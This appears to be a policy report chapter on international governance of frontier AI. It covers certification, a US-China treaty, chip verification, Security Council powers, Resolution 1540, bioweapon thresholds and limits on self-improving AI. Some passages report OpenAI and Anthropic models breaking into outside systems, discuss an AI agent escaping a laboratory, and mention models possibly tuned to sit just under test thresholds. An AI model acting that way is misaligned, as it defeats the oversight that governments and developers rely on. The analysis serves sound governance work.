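In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Members would agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, and the organisation would check whether each country had written them into law and was enforcing them, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries AI chips.

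Suppose Canada passed the audit and a neighbouring country did not. A Canadian company could sell its AI products to every member, while a competitor in the neighbouring country would lose those markets until its government improved its laws. National regulators would inspect developers, so developers would not have to open their laboratories to foreigners. A country with no frontier developers might still need help to write and enforce the laws, but it would have a clear reward for doing so.

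This works badly against a country that everyone depends on. The United States relies on voluntary arrangements with its developers, so it would probably fail an audit that required compulsory testing. Members would then have to ban products made with American AI, which by now could include much of their own software. Few governments would do that, and the United States would almost certainly retaliate. The design also relies on national regulators, who may be lenient with their own country's leading company.

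This organisation would need the UN mainly for legitimacy. If every state could help write the standards and get training to meet them, Pakistan and others would have less reason to see the import ban as gatekeeping. The General Assembly could launch the negotiations, but it could not make anyone apply the ban. That would require a club that included large markets, such as the EU, Japan and India, and the countries that make chips and chip-making machines. The club could begin without the United States or China, but only if access to its combined markets was worth more to developers than the cost of complying.

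### A treaty that starts with the leading AI states

The rival approach begins with the countries that build frontier models. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears AI could cause human extinction, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the size of training runs, ban some research and track AI chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Other states could join later.

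Koopmanschap and Barten base much of their scheme on this draft. Inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips, backed by cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work. Members would normally refuse to send chips or chip-making machines outside the system, and would stop production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work technically for both monitored chips and new ones, but they do not assess whether governments would accept it.

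Hidden chips would again make verification difficult. The smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find holds about 600 times the draft's limit of 16 chips. Inspectors could not search every building that might hold 16 chips, so enforcing the limit would depend on informers and sales records. A treaty aimed only at the largest training runs would be easier to verify, but its limits would have to tighten as training became cheaper.

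A treaty between the United States and China would immediately cover about 90% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' sample. At that stage it would need almost nothing from the UN, but it would need a very small club of the two rivals and the chip-making countries, all willing to let each other's inspectors into their most valuable buildings. Nothing in recent US or Chinese conduct suggests that the two governments are close to this, and they have not even published a definition of the incidents they agreed in September to report to each other.

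The UN would become more important once other states had to join, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a useful precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967, other governments negotiated changes, and the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968. States without nuclear weapons got a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a vaguer promise of disarmament. Many of them feel the nuclear powers never kept the promise to disarm, so they would probably ask for firmer terms in an AI treaty, such as a fixed amount of computing time and seats on the governing board.

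Certification suits rules on deployed models better than limits on training, because a government can keep an unsafe product out of its own market. It does little about a dangerous model that a company trains and uses only internally. Limits on training would need the treaty, and therefore American and Chinese consent.

The countries behind the Call can test the methods without waiting for that consent. Finland, Norway and the United Arab Emirates all host large computing sites and could invite foreign inspectors to count chips, fit sensors and look for a hidden training run that the host had set up as a test. Baker and colleagues likewise recommend testing the methods through pilots and deliberate attempts to defeat the equipment. American and Chinese experts could attend as observers without committing their governments to anything.

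## Enforcing a measure through the Security Council

Inspectors can report that a state has broken a limit, but someone else has to penalize it. The UN Security Council can order every member state to act against the offender. It can also impose duties on all states before any violation occurs, as it did in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. It has not yet used either power to restrain frontier AI.

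### What the Council can order

The Council's 15 members are the five permanent ones and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council decides whether a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If it is, the Council can use its powers under Chapter VII, which range from asset freezes and trade embargoes to military force. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. In 2014 the Council applied the phrase to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, so it could probably apply it to a dangerous AI model too.

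The Security Council is the only venue for governing AI that can bind governments to decisions they have not signed or ratified and cannot opt out of. UN members have promised in the Charter to carry out these decisions, even where another treaty requires something different.

A substantive decision needs nine votes and no veto. An abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member can let a measure pass without endorsing it, though the measure will still bind that member. Any seven elected members can also defeat a resolution by withholding their votes.

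Suppose inspectors discovered that a small country was hiding a data centre where a company was training a banned model. The Council could order all UN members to stop selling chips to that country and to freeze the company's assets. (Taiwan is not a UN member and would have to cooperate voluntarily.) If the data centre were in Texas or Guizhou, the United States or China would veto the order. A permanent member may also protect a friend. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, although it had voted for the sanctions themselves. Critics also point to the Council's paralysis over the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*

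The veto therefore limits how the Council can respond when the IAEA, or an AI agency modelled on it, reports a breach. The Council could punish a weak state without powerful allies, but not the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based.

### Debates, statements and resolutions

Council members take turns presiding for a month, and the president usually picks a subject for a special meeting. In a debate or briefing, each government speaks only for itself and the Council decides nothing. A presidential statement is made on behalf of the whole Council, but all 15 members have to agree to it and it is not binding. The Council adopts resolutions by vote, and these bind states where the Council "decides" that they shall do something, whereas "calls upon" is usually only a request.

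The Council's four formal meetings on AI appear to have produced no resolution or presidential statement. Members have also met informally. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held a session on AI and hate speech in December 2023, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing from an independent group that follows the Council. On 2 September 2026 members discussed how AI could help prevent and resolve conflicts.

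Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, all then members of the Council, issued a joint statement on AI on 31 December 2025 that committed only their own governments. They promised to keep following what AI means for the Council's work but took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, attributes this caution to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

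### From general debate to frontier risk

| Meeting | President | Subject | Briefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Britain | Opportunities and risks of AI for peace and security | António Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Zeng Yi, a Chinese specialist in AI ethics |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | AI and peace and security, from weapons to development | Guterres; Yann LeCun of Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University |
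| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | AI and peace and security, including military uses | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford University |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Safety risks from frontier AI, including loss of control | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face |

At the Council's first meeting on AI, British Foreign Secretary James Cleverly called for global governance of the technology and warned that AI could help states and non-state groups obtain weapons. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted the UN to coordinate guiding principles. The American delegate concentrated on human rights and said no government should use AI to censor or repress people. Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss AI at all and preferred expert talks elsewhere, even if they took several years, according to Reuters' *UN Security Council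 meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). Guterres supported a new UN body and named the IAEA as one possible model.

In December 2024 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, told the Council that AI could make cyber attacks more destructive and harder to trace, and that a malfunctioning weapon could start a conflict by accident. He wanted "rules of the road" and praised the Global Digital Compact, according to the United Nations transcript. Zhang (2024) reported in *China's envoy* that China's Fu Cong objected to discriminatory barriers and to letting a few countries decide how to govern AI.

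LeCun told the same meeting that there was no evidence that existing AI posed an existential risk. He expected future superintelligent systems to stay under human control and asked governments not to hinder open models. Nine months later the Council heard from Bengio, who has warned for years that people could lose control of AI. Each month's president largely decides which experts the Council hears, and members have no scientific staff of their own to help them judge between experts who disagree. *Aware but Unwired*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists this lack of regular technical advice among the Council's main weaknesses on AI.

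The American position had reversed by September 2025, when Michael Kratsios told the Council that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI. British Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy called for formal controls on military AI (Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, 2025). China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). Russia still thought the Council would duplicate work under way elsewhere. The Stimson Center reported that France supported discussion in the Council but wanted it to fit in with the AI summits and other efforts.

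That debate lasted about three hours and covered topics including autonomous weapons, disinformation, peacekeeping, health care and the digital divide. Every government can find something to say on a subject this broad, but it is hard to draft a resolution on it.

### The meeting of September 2026

France narrowed the subject. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called the meeting because OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into outside systems that summer, although both companies had promised to improve security. He gave this reason in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), adding that it would be naive to assume governments knew about every incident. France also had to show that the matter belonged in the Council, so it argued that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical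 fields, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

Stanciuc (2026) noted in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that this was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio asked for the most. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he proposed that nobody should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train as well as to deploy. They would need a licence and liability insurance, as in medicine, aviation or nuclear energy, and would have to report all security incidents. He also said that the companies can slow down, rejecting their argument that competition forces them to go on.

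Bengio's plan puts the burden of proof on developers, even for models they use only internally. But the Council could not issue the licences itself; at most it could order states to set up licensing agencies, and the American and Chinese agencies would do most of the licensing. The burden of proof would also be very hard to meet, because Bengio's UN panel has found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. If regulators demanded such a guarantee, they would have to stop frontier development until researchers found one.

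Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it with human aims, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked governments to agree on how to measure capabilities and assess risks, and to set up fast incident reporting. He also wanted secure channels for governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other of new vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as quoted in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

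Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He said states would also need ways to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. He also proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, along with a system for notifying governments of incidents that matter to global security. Delangue, whose company had been the victim of one such incident, wanted developers to be required to share full records of what their agents do. He warned against fear-based accounts of AI and favoured open-source tools, so that attackers and a few large companies would not be the only ones with powerful models.

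Altman and Amodei have commercial reasons to favour common rules, which would also restrain their competitors, and they give up little by asking governments to act until somebody drafts a law. These motives do not make their proposals wrong. Testing standards and technical warning channels need specialists more than the power to impose sanctions, so the Council would add little to them. It could add much more to Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, because it could make the ban binding on nearly every country in one vote.

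### What the permanent members said

Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk* that Kratsios told the Council worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global structure. He again offered American technology to allies and partners instead. He explicitly included the Council, along with other forums, in his warning that dialogue must not drift "toward global governance". A sponsor therefore cannot assume that the United States, which has a veto in the Council, would accept there what it rejects in the General Assembly.

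Fu Cong again supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and wanted developing countries to have more say. He criticized "small circles" that force countries to take sides, which he said would split technical standards and create new dangers for global security. He also called for better emergency response and cooperation across borders, and for a crackdown on terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs that misuse AI, according to Xinhua. He invited more countries to join WAICO. In the published summary of his speech, Fu did not ask the Council itself to make rules for AI.

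Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must control AI, but said each state should decide on its own controls. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he wanted any international dialogue to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. A binding Council resolution would not meet those conditions, because 15 states would decide for everyone.

Britain and France wanted more. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said the companies had admitted that preventing disaster could not be left to them, and he asked governments to ensure that AI is safe and its developers are transparent. Barrot compared AI to the atom and urged states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and create a global mechanism to govern AI. But Miliband planned to pursue common standards through the G20, not the Council, and Barrot's mechanism would need the United States, Russia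 and China to vote for it or abstain.

All five permanent members accept that people should stay in control of AI, but they disagree about who should make the rules. That disagreement would decide whether almost any resolution on frontier development passes.

### How the Council made law for everyone in 2004

Resolution 1540 is the best precedent for a binding AI measure. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons mainly bind states, and by the early 2000s governments worried that terrorists could exploit weak national laws. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Council to require every country to criminalise the spread of these weapons. A few months later it emerged that the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

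The permanent members negotiated the text privately for months before giving the elected members a draft in March 2004. They could agree because none of them wanted terrorists to have these weapons and the draft did not touch their own arsenals. China seriously objected only to wording on stopping suspicious ships at sea, which the United States removed. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004.

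Under the resolution, all states must:

- refuse to support non-state actors that try to make, obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- pass and enforce laws against such attempts, including laws against helping or financing them
- secure dangerous materials and control their export.

A non-state actor here means a person or organisation acting without the lawful authority of any state. The Council also set up a committee and asked governments to report to it within six months on what they had done.

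Many states shared the aim but disliked the method. India argued that the Council was acting as a legislature and upsetting its balance with the General Assembly. States normally accept new duties by joining a treaty, but this time 15 governments had written general rules for all the others, with no end date. Several states also complained that the nuclear powers were demanding more from everyone else without promising to disarm. Supporters replied that a treaty would take years and that the countries with the weakest controls might never join.

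Pakistan, then an elected member, said that the Council could not legislate for the world, but still voted in favour. The sponsors had made clear that the resolution did not authorise force or sanctions against a state that failed to comply, which made it easier to accept but weakened its enforcement. Any punishment would need another Council decision.

Compliance was slow. Two years later, about a third of UN members had not sent a first report, though by the early 2020s all but about ten had. Some governments also changed their laws. Malaysia, where a factory had made centrifuge parts for Khan's network, passed a broad law on strategic trade in 2010. But controls on biological materials have generally lagged behind those on nuclear ones, and a law does little if the country has no trained inspectors or customs officers. The committee can offer to match governments with foreign experts,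 but it does not inspect anyone or investigate violations.

The permanent members still support the arrangement. In 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to 2032, and Russia agreed to the extension nine months after invading Ukraine. At a briefing on the committee in March 2026, Fu called non-proliferation a global challenge that required attention to every country's security, according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026).

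### What an AI version could require

Resolution 1540 already covers some misuse of AI. It requires states to outlaw attempts by terrorists to make biological weapons, including attempts that use a chatbot. It also requires states to secure technology on their national control lists that could help make these weapons, and to control its export. A government that put the weights of a dangerous biological AI model on its list could therefore argue that the resolution obliged it to protect them. But each government decides whether to list a model, and the resolution does not cover cyber attacks.

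A new resolution could adapt the old duties as follows:

| Duty in resolution 1540 | Possible AI duty | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Do not help non-state actors to get the weapons | Do not give them models or computing power for an attack | A government may not know what a customer plans |
| Outlaw attempts to make or use them | Outlaw the use of AI in biological, chemical, nuclear or major cyber attacks | States disagree about which cyber operations count |
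| Secure dangerous materials | Make developers protect model weights above a capability threshold | There is no agreed threshold, and nobody can secure weights once they are public |
| Control exports | Check large buyers of computing power and stop hosted models from helping attackers | Checks cost money and may reveal customers' secrets |
| Report to a committee | Report new laws and name an emergency contact | The committee would need AI specialists |

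Outlawing misuse would be the easiest of these to agree on. It would require countries such as Kenya, Brazil and the United States to punish the same conduct, so that an attacker could not move to a country without a suitable law. But a criminal law does little to stop an attacker who expects to die in the attack, or an AI agent that no one ordered to attack. The duties on weights and computing power would do more to prevent harm but would cost the leading AI companies more.

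The 2004 model is poorly suited to loss of control. An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory is not a person or organisation, and its developer may have acted lawfully. To address this risk, the Council would have to order states to supervise lawful companies, for example by requiring tests and containment before a model can run. Such an order would make direct demands of the United States and China.

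The committee could not tell from reports whether such supervision was working. Governments can submit the text of a law, as they do now, but checking whether a developer has contained its agents requires access to the developer's systems. The Council could ask an outside body to do the checking, but no international body is ready to do it yet.

### Would the five veto it?

The objection that the permanent members would veto any limit on themselves is persuasive for frontier development. In Pilz and colleagues' sample, two of the five hold about 90% of the computing power, so any effective limit would fall mainly on members with a veto. A proposal to require testing of unreleased models or to cap training runs would almost certainly fail in the Council today.

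The permanent members have much less reason to block a measure against terrorist use of AI. They agreed to Resolution 1540 in 2004 because they all expected to be safer if non-state actors had less access to weapons of mass destruction. China's call for a crackdown on terrorist misuse of AI suggests that a similar shared interest exists now, and the United States has named the same aim for its talks with China. A resolution limited to that aim might pass, perhaps with an American abstention.

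But a shared interest in limiting others would achieve less for AI than it did for nuclear materials. The materials and skills that terrorists might want were scattered across many countries, so new laws in Malaysia or Pakistan could close gaps. The most capable AI models come almost entirely from the United States and China. A resolution that left out the developers of these models would do little about the source of the danger, although it could still help catch people who misuse the models.

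The permanent members may also disagree about which other states to limit. A draft resolution that mentioned chips could bring the dispute over American export controls into the Council and lose the support that a ban on terrorist misuse might have won. Its sponsors would do better to leave trade between states out of the text.

A sponsor could also avoid the argument over AI governance by asking the existing committee to study how AI changes the risk of biological and chemical terrorism. It could propose wording on model security when the Council next revises the committee's mandate. The Center on International Cooperation considers adapting existing bodies more realistic than creating a new one, because the five permanent members lack the consensus a new body would need. This route would cover biological and chemical weapons better than cyber attacks, and it would probably be slow unless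 a serious incident created pressure to act.

The Council can act quickly under pressure. It adopted resolution 1373, which ordered all states to act against terrorist financing, 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An AI-assisted attack might produce the same urgency. Governments that want a careful text should draft one beforehand, because otherwise the permanent members would write it in a hurry and all other states would be bound by it for years.

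### A fair bargain for the other 188

Resolution 1540 formally applied to the permanent members too, but they already had many of the required laws, so most of the new work fell on others. A similar resolution on AI could be more lopsided. Nigeria might have to police people who misuse an American model while the United States accepted no duty to make that model safer. Many governments would see this as the gatekeeping that Pakistan's foreign minister warned against, and would also resent being unable to refuse.

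The fairest remedy would be to give countries with frontier developers duties that match their role. If every state must prosecute attackers, these countries should at least have to make their developers protect dangerous model weights and report thefts. Those duties would make a veto more likely, so a sponsor might have to choose between a fairer resolution and one that could pass. A narrow ban would still be worth having, but other governments could reasonably insist on an expiry date, so that the permanent members would need their support again to renew it.

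A poor country needs a law against AI-assisted attacks and investigators who can recognise them, and wealthy members could pay for the investigators' training. The resolution's sponsor could also let the General Assembly negotiate the definitions first, then ask the Council to make only the agreed duties binding. That would take longer, and the Assembly's text might be vague, but countries outside the Council would have helped to write the rules.

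The elected members can bargain for these terms because the permanent five need at least four of their votes. In 2004 they got an open debate before the vote, and dozens of other countries took part. Seven elected members acting together could demand a draft early enough to consult their regions, and refuse to support it without funding for the countries facing the most new work.

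## Choosing and combining venues: two measures worked through

One venue can rarely do everything a measure requires, so a government usually has to combine several. Two such measures are a common test threshold for AI help with biological weapons, which some leading companies already partly accept, and a verified limit on AI systems that improve their successors, which neither the United States nor China has accepted.

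### A common threshold for biological weapons

Under this measure, developers would run an agreed test on each new frontier model. A model that gave novices too much help with making a biological weapon would need specified safeguards before release. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis.

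The leading American companies already describe their thresholds in similar words. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three set a lower threshold at significant help to people with limited skills or resources, but each company chooses its own tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have treated recent models as over the threshold because they could not rule out that they were, while Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was below it. Outsiders can't tell whether these judgments differ because the models do or only because the tests do.

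No existing test would settle which models are dangerous. On a hard virology exam the best models score about 52% and human experts about 22%, so a high score no longer separates dangerous models from the rest. Trials that compare people working with and without a model measure the danger more directly, but they are small. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic gave no margin of error, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 may be due to chance. A common threshold would have to specify the trial size and the permitted error as well as the multiple.

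In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measured hazardous biological knowledge instead, and found that most models exceeded its threshold. A model can score high on knowledge and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory, so the Chinese and American thresholds could classify the same models differently.

The measure needs the consent of the main developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. It also needs the consent of the US government, which in practice controls foreign testers' access to American models. The Chinese government must agree too, because one untested open release could undo everyone else's safeguards. Britain matters mainly for its testers. Testing can start without the agreement of most other governments, although their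 support would help later.

The natural UN home for the subject is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. It binds 189 states but has no independent inspectors, as Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. On the six tests, it compares with the other plausible venues as follows:

| Venue | Capability holders | Legitimacy | Speed | Skill | Secrecy | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
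| Network of safety institutes | All but China | Weak outside its members | Months | Strong | Untested with hazardous material | None |
| US–China dialogue | Both | Weak elsewhere | Months, if both want it | Strong if testers attend | Fairly good | A political promise |
| AI summits | Both, and the companies | Fair | About a year | Borrowed from members | Poor | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Both | Strong | Years | Biology, but little AI | Poor | Binds states, without inspections |
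| Security Council | Both, with vetoes | Disputed | Weeks in a crisis | None of its own | Limited | Strong |

WAICO, without the United States, could not set the threshold. The best route starts with the people who can build the test and brings in the larger venues once there is something to endorse:

1. British, American and other safety institutes design the trial with the developers. They publish the method and keep the questions secret.
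2. American and Chinese officials use their new AI dialogue to agree on how much help is too much. Each country writes its own secret questions and tests its own models.
3. Both countries run their tests on the same open model, which neither has to hand over. If one finds that novices do 1.5 times as well with the model and the other finds 3 times, they have to repair the tests before relying on them.
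4. Companies accept the threshold at the Geneva summit in 2027, and the EU and other legislators write it into law.
5. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention endorse it, and the richer ones pay to train officials elsewhere. The committee under resolution 1540 could then ask every state to report on its safeguards.

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis doubts that governments are ready for any of this. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), he argues that they lack the shared fear that made nuclear agreements possible, and that biological weapons remain hard to use however much AI helps to design them. He also recalls that in conventional arms talks China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. The joint trial on an open model would help expose a lopsided threshold, though it cannot create political will. NTI's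 *Trump-Xi Summit* urged the two presidents to start work on AI and biological weapons in September 2026, and their dialogue is the obvious place for it.

The route would be failing if the two countries had no agreed method by the time of the Geneva summit, or if their scores for the same open model were still far apart after a second attempt. Several models scoring just below the threshold would also be a bad sign, because developers may be training them to stay under it. The clearest failure would be a company publishing the weights of a model that had crossed the threshold while its government did nothing.

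### A verified limit on AI that improves its successors

If AI greatly speeds up model development, safety testing may fall behind. A limit could require a developer to stop using AI systems to design and train new models once progress passed an agreed speed. The developer could resume once outside inspectors confirmed that people still understood and controlled the work.

Anterola and colleagues worked out such a speed from the companies' own policies. Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal rate of progress, averaged over a year, which amounts to 12 months of extra progress. OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If that means three months, the extra progress is again 12 months, since (5 − 1) × 3 = 12. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating". The common threshold would therefore be progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three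 months.

They tried it on Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold. To cross it, Mythos would have had to gain about 30 points instead of 16.

The index is a good alarm but a poor limit, because it shows how fast a company improved before it had the new model, not how much faster it will improve with the model's help. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower, and a jump in the index might come from extra chips rather than automated research. Inspectors would therefore need to see unreleased models, research logs and records of computing power.

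This limit needs the consent of the American and Chinese governments and of the same developers, who would have to open their internal research to inspection. The cloud companies whose data centres they rent would have to admit inspectors too, and NVIDIA, TSMC and the governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to help track chips.

| Venue | Capability holders | Legitimacy | Speed | Skill | Secrecy | Binding force |
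|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord with six companies | American only | Weak abroad | Months | Depends on the auditors | Good | Voluntary |
| G20, through the Manchester Compact | Both | Fair | About a year | Little of its own | Poor | None |
| US–China treaty | Both | Weak at first | Years, or less after a scare | Strong if companies lend engineers | Fairly good | Strong between the two |
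| New agency open to all UN members | Both, if they join | Strong | Probably five years or more | Would have to recruit | Would have to earn trust | Strong for members |
| Security Council | Both, with vetoes | Disputed | Quick only if neither objects | None of its own | Limited | None against a permanent member |

Only the treaty and the new agency could impose the limit itself, and neither exists, so the first step should be to gather and share information. The White House could ask the external auditors promised under its accord to report how fast each company's models are improving and how much of its research is done by AI. China could collect the same figures from its developers, and the two governments could exchange totals in their dialogue without naming companies. Meanwhile, countries behind the Finnish-Norwegian call could host trial inspections.

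A treaty would come next. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues, presents one hypothetical path to it. The American and Chinese leaders first issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries then increase transparency and gradually admit other states.

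Under the current American administration, this route would probably stop at the exchange of figures. That would still give each government some warning if the other's developers suddenly accelerated. The route would be failing if the auditors' reports left out internal research, if either government refused to share a baseline, or if a company's progress did not fit the computing power it had declared. It would have failed outright if progress crossed the threshold while diplomats were still negotiating, because at five times the old rate, ten years' worth of progress would happen during a two-year negotiation.

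### Starting small or starting with everyone

Both routes begin with a few governments, mainly because, as Lewis argues, each additional participant makes agreement harder. He thinks the UN is the wrong place to start because its membership is so diffuse. But he considers an agreement without China of limited value, and he expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want a seat. Starting with a small group also makes it possible to correct a bad test quickly, before 190 legislatures have copied it.

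The founders will write rules that suit themselves, and when they later widen the group, newcomers can only accept the finished text or stay out. A government that has spent years asking for computing power may well see this as gatekeeping and join a rival body.

Supporters of universal agreement want to avoid that. An AI system that escapes control could harm any country, so every country has a claim to help set the limit. A state that helped write the rule also has more reason to stop a developer from moving forbidden work onto its territory. But governments that oppose a limit can weaken it for everyone during the negotiation and then refuse to ratify what is left. Governments disagree even over weak texts. Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* describes a late-2023 General Assembly resolution that merely stressed the need to understand and address the problems of autonomous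 weapons. Five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it, and eight, including China, abstained.

### The Montreal Protocol

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) calls the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. Only 24 states and the European Economic Community signed on the first day, 16 September 1987, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. When Timor-Leste joined in September 2009, the treaty covered every UN member.

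Members put pressure on outsiders by restricting trade with them in the chemicals, so an outside country that made none of its own risked losing its supply. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* adds that the restrictions stopped companies from moving a factory to an outside country and exporting back to members.

Poorer countries also got easier terms. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay the main cuts by ten years, according to ECOLEX's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. That was not enough for China and India, the two largest developing countries, which joined only after the early members had reopened the deal in 1990 and agreed to create a fund to pay for the change.

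This supports starting small more than it supports starting with a closed club. The UN's environment programme hosted the negotiations, any state could join from the beginning, and the first signatories included Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico and Senegal. The United States, a leading producer of the chemicals, also wanted the treaty. Companies could develop substitutes, and inspectors could measure output in tonnes. But the country with the most to restrain opposes a limit on self-improving AI, and there is no obvious substitute for the technology.

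The protocol's condition for taking effect would transfer well to an AI treaty. The protocol required ratification by at least 11 members that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. An AI treaty could use shares of computing power instead. In Pilz and colleagues' sample, the United States alone would meet a two-thirds condition, so the clause would not protect it from being bound without China. A 90% condition would bind neither country until both had ratified, since everyone except China holds only 85%. That would address the fear of stopping alone, but it would also let either country keep the treaty from taking effect.

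### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created it in 1989 with 16 members, and it still has only about 40. But its regional bodies extend the standards to more than 200 countries and territories, according to FATF (2026).

FATF exerts much of its influence through its lists. It has no authority over a bank in Kenya, but Kenya is on its "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and regulators elsewhere pass the list on to their own financial firms. In *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, for example, New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs tells firms to keep up to date with the list. Firms may then ask more questions about Kenyan payments or avoid them, even though FATF asks them not to cut off whole classes of customers. The Kenyan government can get the country off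 the list by completing an agreed plan and passing an inspection visit.

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in February. By October, after further changes, this "grey list" had 18, none of which is a FATF member in its own right. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left the list that month, so governments evidently do change their laws to get off it.

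The lists have much less effect on a country that has little left to lose. *International cooperation* (2026), from Finland's financial regulator FIN-FSA, notes that Iran has left most of its plan undone since 2016, even though it is on the stricter "black list". The most powerful members are also hard to discipline. In 2016, FATF found serious gaps in American rules on anonymous companies, but it has never listed the United States.

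An AI club could use similar lists against countries that let customers rent large amounts of computing power without checks. Chip makers and cloud companies would treat the listed countries as risky, which would give those countries a reason to introduce checks. The lists would help enforce either measure once the United States and China had agreed to it, but they would not help secure that agreement, because no group could credibly threaten to cut either country off.

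FATF also shows how a club can gain legitimacy from outside its original membership. In 2005 the Security Council urged all states to apply FATF's standards, and in 2007, 18 years after FATF was founded, China joined. Non-members still had little say in writing the standards. An AI club could do better by giving developing countries seats on the body that decides who goes on a list.

### The price of many venues

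Working through four or five venues also makes it harder for governments with few AI specialists to take part. Tanner and colleagues list five meetings between 15 June and 10 July 2026, three of them in Geneva in the same week, followed by one in Shanghai a week later. The United States can send a different team to each, but a ministry with two AI specialists has to choose and may miss the meeting where others draft the text. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this paradox, in which there are many frameworks but few steady participants.

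Duplication can waste time and weaken a measure. The Manchester Compact, the Finnish-Norwegian call and the Paris declaration of November 2026 all support independent evaluation of frontier models. If each produces its own biological test, a developer can pass the easiest one and claim to meet an international standard. Governments can also choose the forum that suits them. One that dislikes a limit on automated research could cite the Carolina Principles, which discourage new regulation, and stay out of the Compact.

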